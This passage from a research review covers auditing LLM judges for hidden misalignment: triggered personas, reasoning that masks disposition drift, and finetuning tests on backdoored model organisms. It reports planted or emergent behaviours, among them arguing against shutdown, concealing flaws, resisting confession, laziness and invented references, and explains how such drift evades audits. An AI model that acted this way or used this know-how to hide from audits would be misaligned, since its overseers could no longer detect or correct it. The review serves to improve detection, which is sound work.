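The auditor then repeats the test in plain prose, and again in a template with a trivial change, such as Roman numerals for the scores. The altered template is needed as a control because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such superficial changes shifted the scores of every judge it tested. The auditor should also run all three versions on the base model.

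Suppose the fraud wins 6% of the time in the judge's real template and 1% in the other two versions. If the base model's rate in the real template was 12%, judge training halved a tendency that testing with the plain version would have missed in both models. If it was 1%, judge training either created the tendency or brought out a latent one.

### When the auditor doesn't know the harmful data

The template test works only if something in it resembles the harmful training data. An auditor of a downloaded model may not know what that data was, and Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor is unlikely to guess the cue.

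Even knowing the data might not be enough. The researchers repeated the Hitler experiment with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was intended to stop the persona from spreading. In most training runs, the persona rarely appeared without a system prompt. But in some runs it came back when they gave the model the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

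The problem is smaller for a judge than for a general assistant, because a cue that never appears in the judge's inputs can't affect its verdicts. The developer knows the template but not the questions and answers that will fill it. An auditor can sample these from real use, covering as many subjects and formats as possible. Many of the cues in these experiments were broad, such as any mention of the sea, so a varied sample may well include one.

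Murray and colleagues' tool SURF automates the search for unknown cues. It begins with a long list of prompt features, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer", and combines up to five at random. One model writes prompts with those features, the model under test responds, and a third scores each response from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour. SURF keeps the worst cases and gives each feature a weight

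w(a) = Σ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over the saved cases whose prompts had feature a, and sⱼ is the score of case j. Features with higher weights appear more often in the next round. A round typically has 360 prompts, and scores usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds.

In one example from the search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Most of the failures that Murray and colleagues retested still occurred in tens of per cent of responses after rewording. To adapt SURF to a judge, an auditor could use features of judging prompts and give a high score whenever the judge picks an answer known to be worse.

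SURF would struggle with rare behaviour, however. At a rate of 0.41%, a round of 360 prompts would produce only one or two bad responses even if every prompt contained the cue, leaving little to guide the search. SURF also requires the auditor to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance.

An auditor with access to the weights can look for signs of the disposition itself. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations that responds to text by morally questionable characters. When only 5% of the training data was bad code or bad health advice, this feature was already more active than before fine-tuning, although the misalignment tests still found 0% misalignment. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the harmful training, which someone who downloads a base model may not have. But a judge's developer has the base model and could check whether judge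 training reduced the feature's activity or only improved the answers.

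## A fine-tuned reasoning model whose answers did not show its drift

Whether a model's misalignment shows can depend on a cue in the prompt or on a setting that the operator controls. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew.

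Some judges reason before giving a verdict and others give a score immediately, so audit findings from one mode may not apply to the other.

### Measuring drift with known doses

Kaplan measures drift as the change in how often a model gives the aligned answer to three fixed sets of questions. The first set tests self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. The second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets each have 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts per set. The third has 35 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the answers into categories, and a hedged answer counts as not aligned.

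Kaplan trained two models on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share with harmful answers to create drift of known strength. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase. Kaplan compared each model with a version trained only on correct advice, instead of with the original model, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

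Every version answered every prompt twice. Both answers came from the same weights, so any difference between them is noise. In this null test, the 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Different wordings of the same question aren't independent, so the uncertainty estimates come from resampling whole questions. (For the same reason, the eight-question test used in many studies of emergent misalignment has only eight independent items, however often researchers repeat them.) The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that was about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on and about 8 with reasoning off, where answers varied more. Halving this threshold takes four times as many questions. When a comparison detects no drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around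 zero that contains the comparison's 90% interval, to show how much drift the test could have missed.

### The same weights in two modes

The self-interest rows below give the percentage-point change in aligned answers relative to the version trained on correct advice. The medical rows give the share of harmful answers to questions outside the training data. The last row gives a measurement from inside the model, as a share of its value at 100%.

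| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
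| Harmful medical advice, Llama | – | – | 26% | 40% | 53% |
| Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75%, Qwen's answers after reasoning were within 3 points of the reference on self-interest, but this holds only for the mode Kaplan tested. Without reasoning, the same version was 30 points less aligned.

Averaging over many dispositions could also have hidden the change. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the overall score across seven dispositions barely changed after fully harmful training, although self-interest fell by about 18 points.

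One side result is closer to judge training because it involves no harmful data. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, which could be noise. Reasoning may therefore also hide the loss of refusals that harmless fine-tuning causes. But Kaplan had not planned this comparison, and 35 requests give only a rough estimate.

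### Reading the drift from activations

The internal readings use a method that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They find a direction for a trait such as power-seeking in the original model's activations, much as Hahm and colleagues did for steering, but they compare system prompts that express the trait with others that contradict it. They read the activations at the last token of the input. The drift is (h − h₀)·d, where d is the direction, scaled to length one, and h₀ and h are the average activations on 115 neutral prompts before and after fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor on seven such readings. On kinds of fine-tuning data that were not used to train it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

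In Kaplan's Qwen models, the power-seeking reading rose with the dose. At the 75% dose, it had reached 71% of its full shift, and so had the self-interest drift measured with reasoning off. This agreement is the best evidence that the harmful training had changed the model well before the change appeared in the answers it gave with reasoning on.

However, the readings do not reliably show whether a change is harmful. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content added to that shift, yet the model trained on correct advice had not become less aligned on self-interest. An auditor who compared only the original and fine-tuned models would have seen a large shift in "power-seeking" whether or not the training data included harmful content. Two training runs on the same data also produced readings that differed by up to about 20%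 of the full shift.

### What the reasoning did to the answers

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift on self-interest. When Kaplan stopped the 75% version after 256 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, the drift fell from 21 points to 5, although most of the reasoning was unfinished. Letting the model reason for longer hid little more of the drift.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. In this run, drift at 75% was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. So the content matters, but it is uncertain whether filler helps at all, because its difference from no reasoning was clear in only one of four comparisons.

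A more worrying possibility is that the model reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then wrote a good answer to hide it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen this in their model that learned to cheat. Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning the same way as the answers. In the 75% version, 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers were aligned, and only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. In the 100% version, mismatches more often combined aligned reasoning with a misaligned answer. The test found no sign of deliberate hiding, but it is coarse because the scorer had been checked only on answers.

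Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Alternatively, the model's original safety training may override the new inclination when the model reasons. Reasoning also pushes every version's score towards the top of the scale, where scores can differ less, but that can't explain a 30-point gap. Adding reasoning to the harmful training data would test the first explanation. If it is right, the drift should then appear both with and without reasoning.

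### Reasoning can also make answers worse

These results come from two small models and from data chosen to cause harm. Most doses had only one training run, and readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to 3 points. The questions also looked like tests to two AI judges, who rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from one. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is some reassurance, but this comparison wouldn't expose a model that hides its drift on purpose.

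Other experiments found that reasoning made models less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that released Qwen3 models of all four sizes tested gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, although the increase in the largest could be due to chance. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 40.8% of answers were unsafe with reasoning and 31.7% without. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave misaligned answers to 30.2% of HarmBench requests with reasoning and 4.5% without.

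*SIGMA* (2026) fits the first of Kaplan's explanations better. It describes models that learned to reason about safety rules, and switching off their reasoning reduced their improvement on two or three of four benchmarks. In both studies, the effect of training was clearest in the mode used for training. The released Qwen3 models don't obviously follow this pattern, so an auditor can't tell in advance which mode will be safer.

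### An audit with reasoning and a judge without it

The same judge may run with or without reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard model that either labels content safe or unsafe immediately or reasons first, depending on a marker in its input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that reasoning made Qwen3 judges much more accurate on mathematics and code but helped little, and sometimes hurt, on safety and factual knowledge. To save computation, they propose a router that decides case by case whether the judge should reason. The router would also determine which of the judge's dispositions could affect each verdict.

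Suppose a developer wants a judge for answers to health questions and downloads a base model that someone has already fine-tuned on medical data, three-quarters of it harmful. An auditor tests the model in its default setting, with reasoning on. If it behaves like Kaplan's 75% version, it gives harmful answers to about 5 of 240 medical questions and looks normal on self-interest, so it might well pass.

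To save money, the developer then has the judge compare two answers and reply with a single letter, without reasoning. In that mode, the base model would have given harmful answers to 42% of the same questions. Nobody has measured how often such a model would prefer harmful advice written by someone else. If it did so in 15% of pairs without reasoning and 1% with it, 10,000 single-letter comparisons would yield 1,500 bad verdicts, compared with the roughly 100 the developer would have expected from the audit.

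Judge training could reduce this number, depending on whether the model reasons during training. Training on thousands of correct one-letter verdicts on health answers would counter the drift in the mode where it appears. But a developer might instead train the judge to reason, as Whitehouse and colleagues did, and switch the reasoning off later. If Kaplan's first explanation is right, that training would do much less to correct the direct verdicts. The judge would have passed its tests with reasoning on, and would then run in a mode that neither the audit nor the training had covered.

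The auditor can avoid this by testing the base model and the finished judge on the same pairs of answers, in every mode the developer plans to use. Counting missing verdicts also helps. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the original Qwen, its answers didn't become less aligned, but it ran out of tokens and left 55 of 790 questions unanswered. With correct exchanges in the prompt, it answered all 790. A reasoning judge that reads harmful text might fail in the same way, and dropping the unfinished cases would make it look more reliable than it is.

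### When a grader's errors cancel

An AI model usually grades the answers in these tests, and it makes mistakes. Kaplan argues that these mistakes matter less for measuring drift than for measuring safety. If the grader has the same biases when it scores answers from before and after fine-tuning, they cancel out in the comparison, so the grader need not be more capable than the model it grades. The comparison would still miss a change that the grader cannot detect at all.

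The cancellation is only partial. Let p be the true rate of bad answers, α the share of good answers that the grader marks as bad, and β the share of bad answers it misses. The measured rate is

α + (1 − α − β)p.

If α and β stay the same, the measured change is (1 − α − β) times the true change. The constant α cancels out, but the measured change is still smaller than the true one. In a check, Kaplan's medical grader wrongly flagged none of the correct answers and missed 23% of the harmful ones. If those rates held for Qwen's answers, the measured 54% of harmful advice would correspond to a true rate of about 70%.

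If the error rates change between the two models, the biases don't cancel. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in the measured change is b₂ − b₁, where b = α(1 − p) − βp for each condition. The study's grader scored well overall (F₁ = 0.916), but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of good answers, depending on the prompt. Each of these rates is based on fewer than 40 answers. On 300 matched cases, one prompt raised false claims by 9.3 points when measured with the grader, but by only 2.3 points when measured with a separate reference model, a rise that could be chance.

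Crayton varied the prompt rather than the weights, but fine-tuning can change a model's style as much as a prompt does. The null test would not reveal the problem because its two samples come from the same model, so the grader makes errors at the same rate on both.

A developer can correct the measured rate m with the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025),

p = (m − α) / (1 − α − β),

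after estimating α and β from answers that people have labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why each model needs its own estimates. On biology questions, the value of 1 − α − β for one grader was 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Applying one model's error rates to both can confidently pick the wrong model as the better one. To compare a base model with the judge made from it, people would therefore need to label answers from both.

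### How much fine-tuning adds to the noise

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary when nothing that should affect them has changed. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on everyday instructions, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each one fulfilled. Repeated tests of the same weights generally varied more after fine-tuning. Given the same racist request, one fine-tuned model scolded the user in one sample and wrote the racist text in another.

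They also trained each model five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A developer who trains one judge and finds it 5 points less safe than its base model therefore can't be sure another run would show the same drop. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their intervals, but there were only three pairs. Training the judge at least twice would show how much of the drift depends on the seed.

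The Llama model lost much less safety when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers than when they fine-tuned it on human-written answers to the same questions. A judge trained by reinforcement learning also learns from its own writing, so it might lose less safety than a judge that copies a stronger model's verdicts, but no one seems to have compared the two.

The choice of questions can reverse the conclusion about a model's safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as safer on one benchmark and less safe on another after training on school mathematics.

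### Testing a judge that gives only verdicts

For a judge that replies only with a letter or a number, an auditor could write a matched pair of answers to each of Kaplan's questions, such as one in which an assistant accepts server access it doesn't need and one in which it declines. The judge's choices across all six wordings would show which behaviour it approves of rather than how it would behave itself, but its scores depend on what it approves of.

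The base model has to answer in the same format, because a change of format between the two tests could look like drift. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions can get past a model's refusals. The verdict in the new format needs no separate grader, but the auditor still has to run each pair in both orders.

The null test would also need to change. With randomness switched off, a one-letter judge should give the same verdict twice, so the test would return zero and would not measure noise. The auditor could instead compare two halves of the wordings, and use the probability of each letter to detect shifts too small to change a verdict. For a reward model, the equivalent is the gap between the two scores, divided by the typical spread of its scores because training can stretch the whole scale.

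As in the test for inherited values, the judge would be compared with a second judge trained on the same verdicts but starting from a base model without the suspected drift. Adding a known share of bad verdicts to further training runs would show how large a drift the test can detect.

Internal readings are still possible because the method takes them at the end of the input, before the model writes anything. They would work even for a reward model, but would need recalibrating. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the size of the drift levelled off within ten steps and no longer tracked how misaligned the model had become. Learning to judge would probably move the readings too, just as training on correct medical advice did, so only the difference from the reference judge would be informative.

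A judge is easier to test than a chatbot in one respect. Its everyday inputs are already instructions and answers to grade, so an auditor can mix in test pairs that look much like its real work.

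## Fine-tuning a small share of the weights to expose hidden behaviour

If a little fine-tuning can bring back a dormant behaviour, an auditor can use fine-tuning to test for one. The auditor trains a copy of the model on overt examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how fast it learns. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn it faster than one that lacks it. But almost any model will learn almost any behaviour with enough training, so the auditor has to limit the training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by letting training change only a small share of the parameters.

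The idea comes from research on capabilities. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training but differ in how much training they need to appear. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues trained as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. Such a small number of parameters can hardly store a new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. According to *Bits That Count*, a single training example is often enough to unlock much of a latent capability.

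Fine-tuning also works well for exposing capabilities that were hidden deliberately. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal a capability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without one. Fine-tuning worked best, and steering the models' activations was ineffective.

Kane and colleagues apply the idea to behaviours the model can show but rarely does. Here the test has to distinguish an inclination from an ability, which is harder because any capable model can write a flattering answer if asked.

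### The procedure and the ratio

The auditor first collects a few hundred examples of the behaviour, with no trigger in the prompts. Training then runs for 100 steps on a random share p of the trainable parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Every few steps, the model answers prompts it hasn't trained on, and another model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour. The auditor repeats this for several values of p, including 100%, and calculates

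R(p) = e(p) / e(100%),

where e(p) is the score after training a share p of the parameters. If R(5%) is close to 1, training a twentieth of the parameters has brought out the behaviour about as fully as training all of them. Dividing by the full-training score allows for the fact that some behaviours are harder to learn than others.

R means little without a baseline. To get one, the auditor can run the same training on a control model of similar size that probably lacks the behaviour, or teach the original model a control behaviour it probably doesn't have.

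The test works only when p is large enough for training to bring out an existing behaviour but too small for it to create a new one. With too few trainable parameters, no model learns anything, so R is near zero whether or not the behaviour was already there. With too many, training can create the behaviour from scratch, so the control's R rises towards that of the tested model. At 100%, R equals 1 for every model by definition. The useful range was mostly between 3% and 25% in these experiments, but it varied by model and behaviour, so an auditor has to try several values of p.

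### Five models that ten attacks couldn't tell from their controls

Kane and colleagues began with five model organisms, models that they had deliberately given a flaw. Each was a version of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told in its system prompt that nobody would review its answers. One accepted faulty reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one recommended tempting quick fixes, one argued against shutting AI systems down, and one stopped partway through lists of tasks. Each had a control model trained on the same kinds of prompt, but always with good answers.

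Under ten prompting attacks, the organisms and the controls revealed the flaws at indistinguishable rates. Five attacks supplied the opening words of a confession for the model to continue, and the other five had it complete a third-person description of the flaw.

The attacks were a fairly weak comparison, though. One started the model's answer with "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", and a model without the flaw may well finish that sentence too. The attacks were also designed to get the models to describe the flaw rather than show it. An auditor who told the models that nobody was reviewing their answers would have seen the misbehaviour directly, and that is a fairly obvious thing to try.

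After limited-parameter finetuning on 450 open examples, with 5% of the parameters free to change, every model organism showed its own flaw more strongly than its control did. The gap was usually widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change, but for laziness, the habit of leaving lists unfinished, it was widest at 10% to 50%.

An auditor of a real model may have no control model, so the researchers also trained each organism on all five sets of examples, again at 5%. Four of the five recovered nearly all of their own flaw but not of the others. The exception was laziness, which every model struggled to learn, including the organism that already had it. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, because the laziness examples are lists and the others are prose. If they are right, the test may also need adjusting for judges, which often output a letter or a number.

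### Seven AuditBench models

The researchers had built those five organisms themselves and trained them on open examples of the exact behaviour they had planted. For a harder test, they used models from a public collection described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and smaller models based on Qwen3 14B. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it.

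Kane and colleagues chose Qwen versions trained first on conversations and then with an explicit penalty for confessions. Among the Llama models, those trained this way were the hardest for Sheshadri and colleagues' automated auditor.

This time the examples were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it. One model invents references when asked for sources on AI safety. Its examples gave it a correct reference and had it add a wrong author, such as Stuart Russell on a paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote alone. Another model withholds help that might harm animals. In its examples, it pushed vegan food on people who had asked for meat recipes. With 200 examples per behaviour and five training runs each, all seven models learned their examples faster than ordinary Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters could change.

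The researchers selected the seven models from a group of 13. They had decided in advance to keep a model only if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and much more often than ordinary Qwen did. The six they dropped included models that flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves or secretly favour Russian interests. These behaviours are the closest to the biases that would matter in a judge, and the researchers haven't yet shown that the test can find them.

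The control, ordinary Qwen3-14B, is also weaker here than in the first experiment. It hadn't been through the two rounds of extra training that produced the AuditBench models, and that training may have made them quicker to take on unusual behaviour of any kind. An AuditBench model with a different hidden behaviour would have been a better control.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Unlike Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if distressed after failing at a task over several turns of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained all three on distressed answers to puzzles, Gemma needed only 15% to 25% of the LoRA parameters to show as much distress as it did with all of them. With the same shares, the other two showed much less distress than they did with all the parameters.

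In a second experiment, Gemma learned distress and two control behaviours (answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence). At 5%, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls.

The raw scores show that 0.89 needs some care. Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, 35 after training 5% of the parameters and 39 after training all of them. R would therefore have been 0.38 with no training at all. The researchers also report a version that subtracts the starting score,

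G(p) = (e(p) − e(0)) / (e(100%) − e(0)),

which comes to about 0.83 for these scores. The result also depends on when training stops. Under full training, Gemma's distress peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39, below the 42 to 51 reached by training 10% to 25% of the parameters, so R rose above 1. Dividing by the peak instead would lower R at 5% from 0.89 to 0.57. Distress still stands out clearly from Greek and birds, but the exact value isn't a reliable measure of how strong a disposition is.

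The best evidence comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because an independent method had already searched that model for the same behaviours. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to find prompts that make six open models behave strangely, and catalogued more than 1,300 patterns. For this Qwen model, the search found prompts that made it claim to have run code it hadn't run. In about a million attempts, the search found no prompt that made the model lash out in anger, and in about 920,000, it found none that made the model recommend hard drugs.

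Kane and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of each behaviour. Before that, it scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three, so an ordinary test with the same prompts would have found almost nothing. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for invented code execution (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Anger first appeared at 10% (R = 0.24) and drug recommendations at 15% (R = 0.11).

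Safety training could also explain this gap. It probably opposes angry outbursts and drug recommendations more directly than false claims about running code, and that opposition could make those two behaviours slower to learn even for a model with a hidden tendency towards them. A closer control would be another kind of false claim that the search had failed to find, such as the model saying it had opened a file.

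### Testing a base model and its judge

Nobody has run this test on a base model and the judge made from it, but the design carries over fairly directly. Suppose a developer suspects that a base model favours one company. Each training example would compare two answers and give a verdict for the worse one, which mentions the company. The score e would be how often the model picks the company's answer in new pairs, minus how often it picks the same answer when an invented company's name replaces the real one. A prompt would make the base model answer in the judge's format. Short outputs needn't rule the method out, since Kane and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared learning speed using one-token answers to multiple-choice questions.

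The developer would also need two biases for comparison. One is a harmless bias that both models are known to have, such as a preference for bullet points. The other is a bias that neither model should have, such as a preference for answers that mention a particular river.

All the numbers in the table below are invented. Each cell gives the base model's value, then the judge's. The last three numeric columns show G at 5% of the parameters, because some starting scores aren't zero.

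| Case | Company bias in ordinary tests | Company bias, G | Known bias, G | New bias, G | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.05 → 0.06 | persistence of a latent bias |
| B | 20% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.05 → 0.06 | concealment |
| C | 20% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.06 | perhaps erasure |
| D | 20% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.01 | ambiguous, the judge learns more slowly |
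| E | 0% → 0% | 0.10 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.60 | ambiguous, the judge learns faster |
| F | 0% → 0% | 0.10 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.05 → 0.06 | perhaps a new latent bias |

In case B, judge training has stopped the bias from showing, but the judge relearns it almost as easily as the base model does. In case C, the judge learns it hardly faster than a bias it never had. This would happen if judge training had erased the bias, but training on many verdicts against the company could also slow relearning without removing it. The auditor should repeat the test at 10% and 20% and with different examples before concluding that the bias is gone.

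Cases D and E are ambiguous because judge training can change how fast a model learns in general. A judge that has settled into a narrow format may learn more slowly from any further training. In case D, G fell by 0.55 for the company bias and by 0.58 for the known bias, so slower learning would explain the whole drop, and the company bias may or may not have survived. In case E, the judge now learns any grading rule faster, including the one about the river. Without the comparison biases, D would look like erasure and E like a newly created bias.

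The developer needs the known bias too, because the new bias is already close to zero in the base model and so can't reveal slower learning by itself.

A ratio can also look normal when the judge has barely learned. Suppose both models start at zero. The base model reaches 35 when 5% of its parameters are fine-tuned and 50 when all of them are, while the judge reaches 3 and 5. The ratios, 0.70 and 0.60, look similar, but the judge's scores are too small to trust, so the developer should always check the scores as well.

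As with drift measurement, the best safeguard is a reference judge made from an unbiased base model. If the company bias is simply easy to learn, the reference judge will learn it quickly too.

The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute. Two models, three biases, five shares of the parameters and three repeats make 90 training runs. Kane and colleagues' runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took 14 to 89 minutes each on one GPU, so the total would be roughly 21 to 134 GPU-hours. Adding a reference base model and its judge would double that.

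### What the auditor has to know already

The auditor must name the behaviour and write examples of it. The AuditBench results show that the examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly, but nobody knows how close they need to be. An auditor who tests for favouritism towards a company will probably learn nothing about whether the judge is lenient towards insecure code.

A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger either. In case A, the developer would know that the judge probably has a latent preference for the company, but not which inputs would bring it out. The probable preference may be enough reason to choose another base model.

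Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Sheshadri and colleagues provide a way to do this with an automated auditor that questions a model without knowing what is wrong with it, then makes ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when the auditor also had a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to complete.

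Those figures can't be compared directly with the seven successes out of seven, because Kane and colleagues knew what they were looking for. A fairer comparison would give the automated auditor limited-parameter finetuning as one of its tools, though this might not help much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools which produce good evidence on their own often don't improve the auditor's results, because it underuses them, can't separate the evidence from noise or draws the wrong conclusion. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

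### Guessing the behaviour from the training data

Reading the judge's training data might suggest which behaviours to test for. Ye and colleagues measured how well people and models can do this, using some of the datasets they had built to produce surprising side effects.

Most of these datasets contain about 150 ordinary questions and answers. One contains advice on houseplants, lazy coworkers and travel in Japan. A small model trained on it sometimes responded to criticism with repeated apologies and signs of distress. The researchers showed 64 datasets to 21 people who work on machine learning and asked them to pick each one's side effect from eight options. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same task.

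Most datasets turned out to cause more than one of the eight behaviours, so there are two ways to count a correct answer.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | about 50% | 12.5% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance on either measure. The model did much better, but its 86% score depends heavily on one answer, resistance to shutdown. It usually chose this when it missed the intended behaviour, and two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause it. The 57% score therefore better indicates how well the model read the data.

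A developer therefore can't rule out hidden behaviour in a judge by having people inspect its training data and find nothing wrong. Having an AI read the data too would help, but it also misses many cases. The human and AI readers were both helped by a list of eight behaviours to choose from, which a real auditor wouldn't have. For 19% of the datasets in the full collection, none of the four side effects that another model proposed on its own matched the intended one.

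These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary judging data, since Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with surprising effects and many of the effects were weak. In the houseplant example, only 11 of 80 answers showed any loss of composure. The datasets also taught models to answer questions rather than give verdicts. But the figures understate the problem in another respect, because behavioural couplings come partly from what the base model learned earlier, and even someone who understood the judging data perfectly could miss that cause.

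A developer could train a small model on the judging data and test it for side effects instead of trying to predict them. Ye and colleagues found most of their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five of the other models they tried. That figure was 53% for the datasets that all three of their AI readers had misjudged, so a trial run is least dependable for the data that is hardest to judge by reading.
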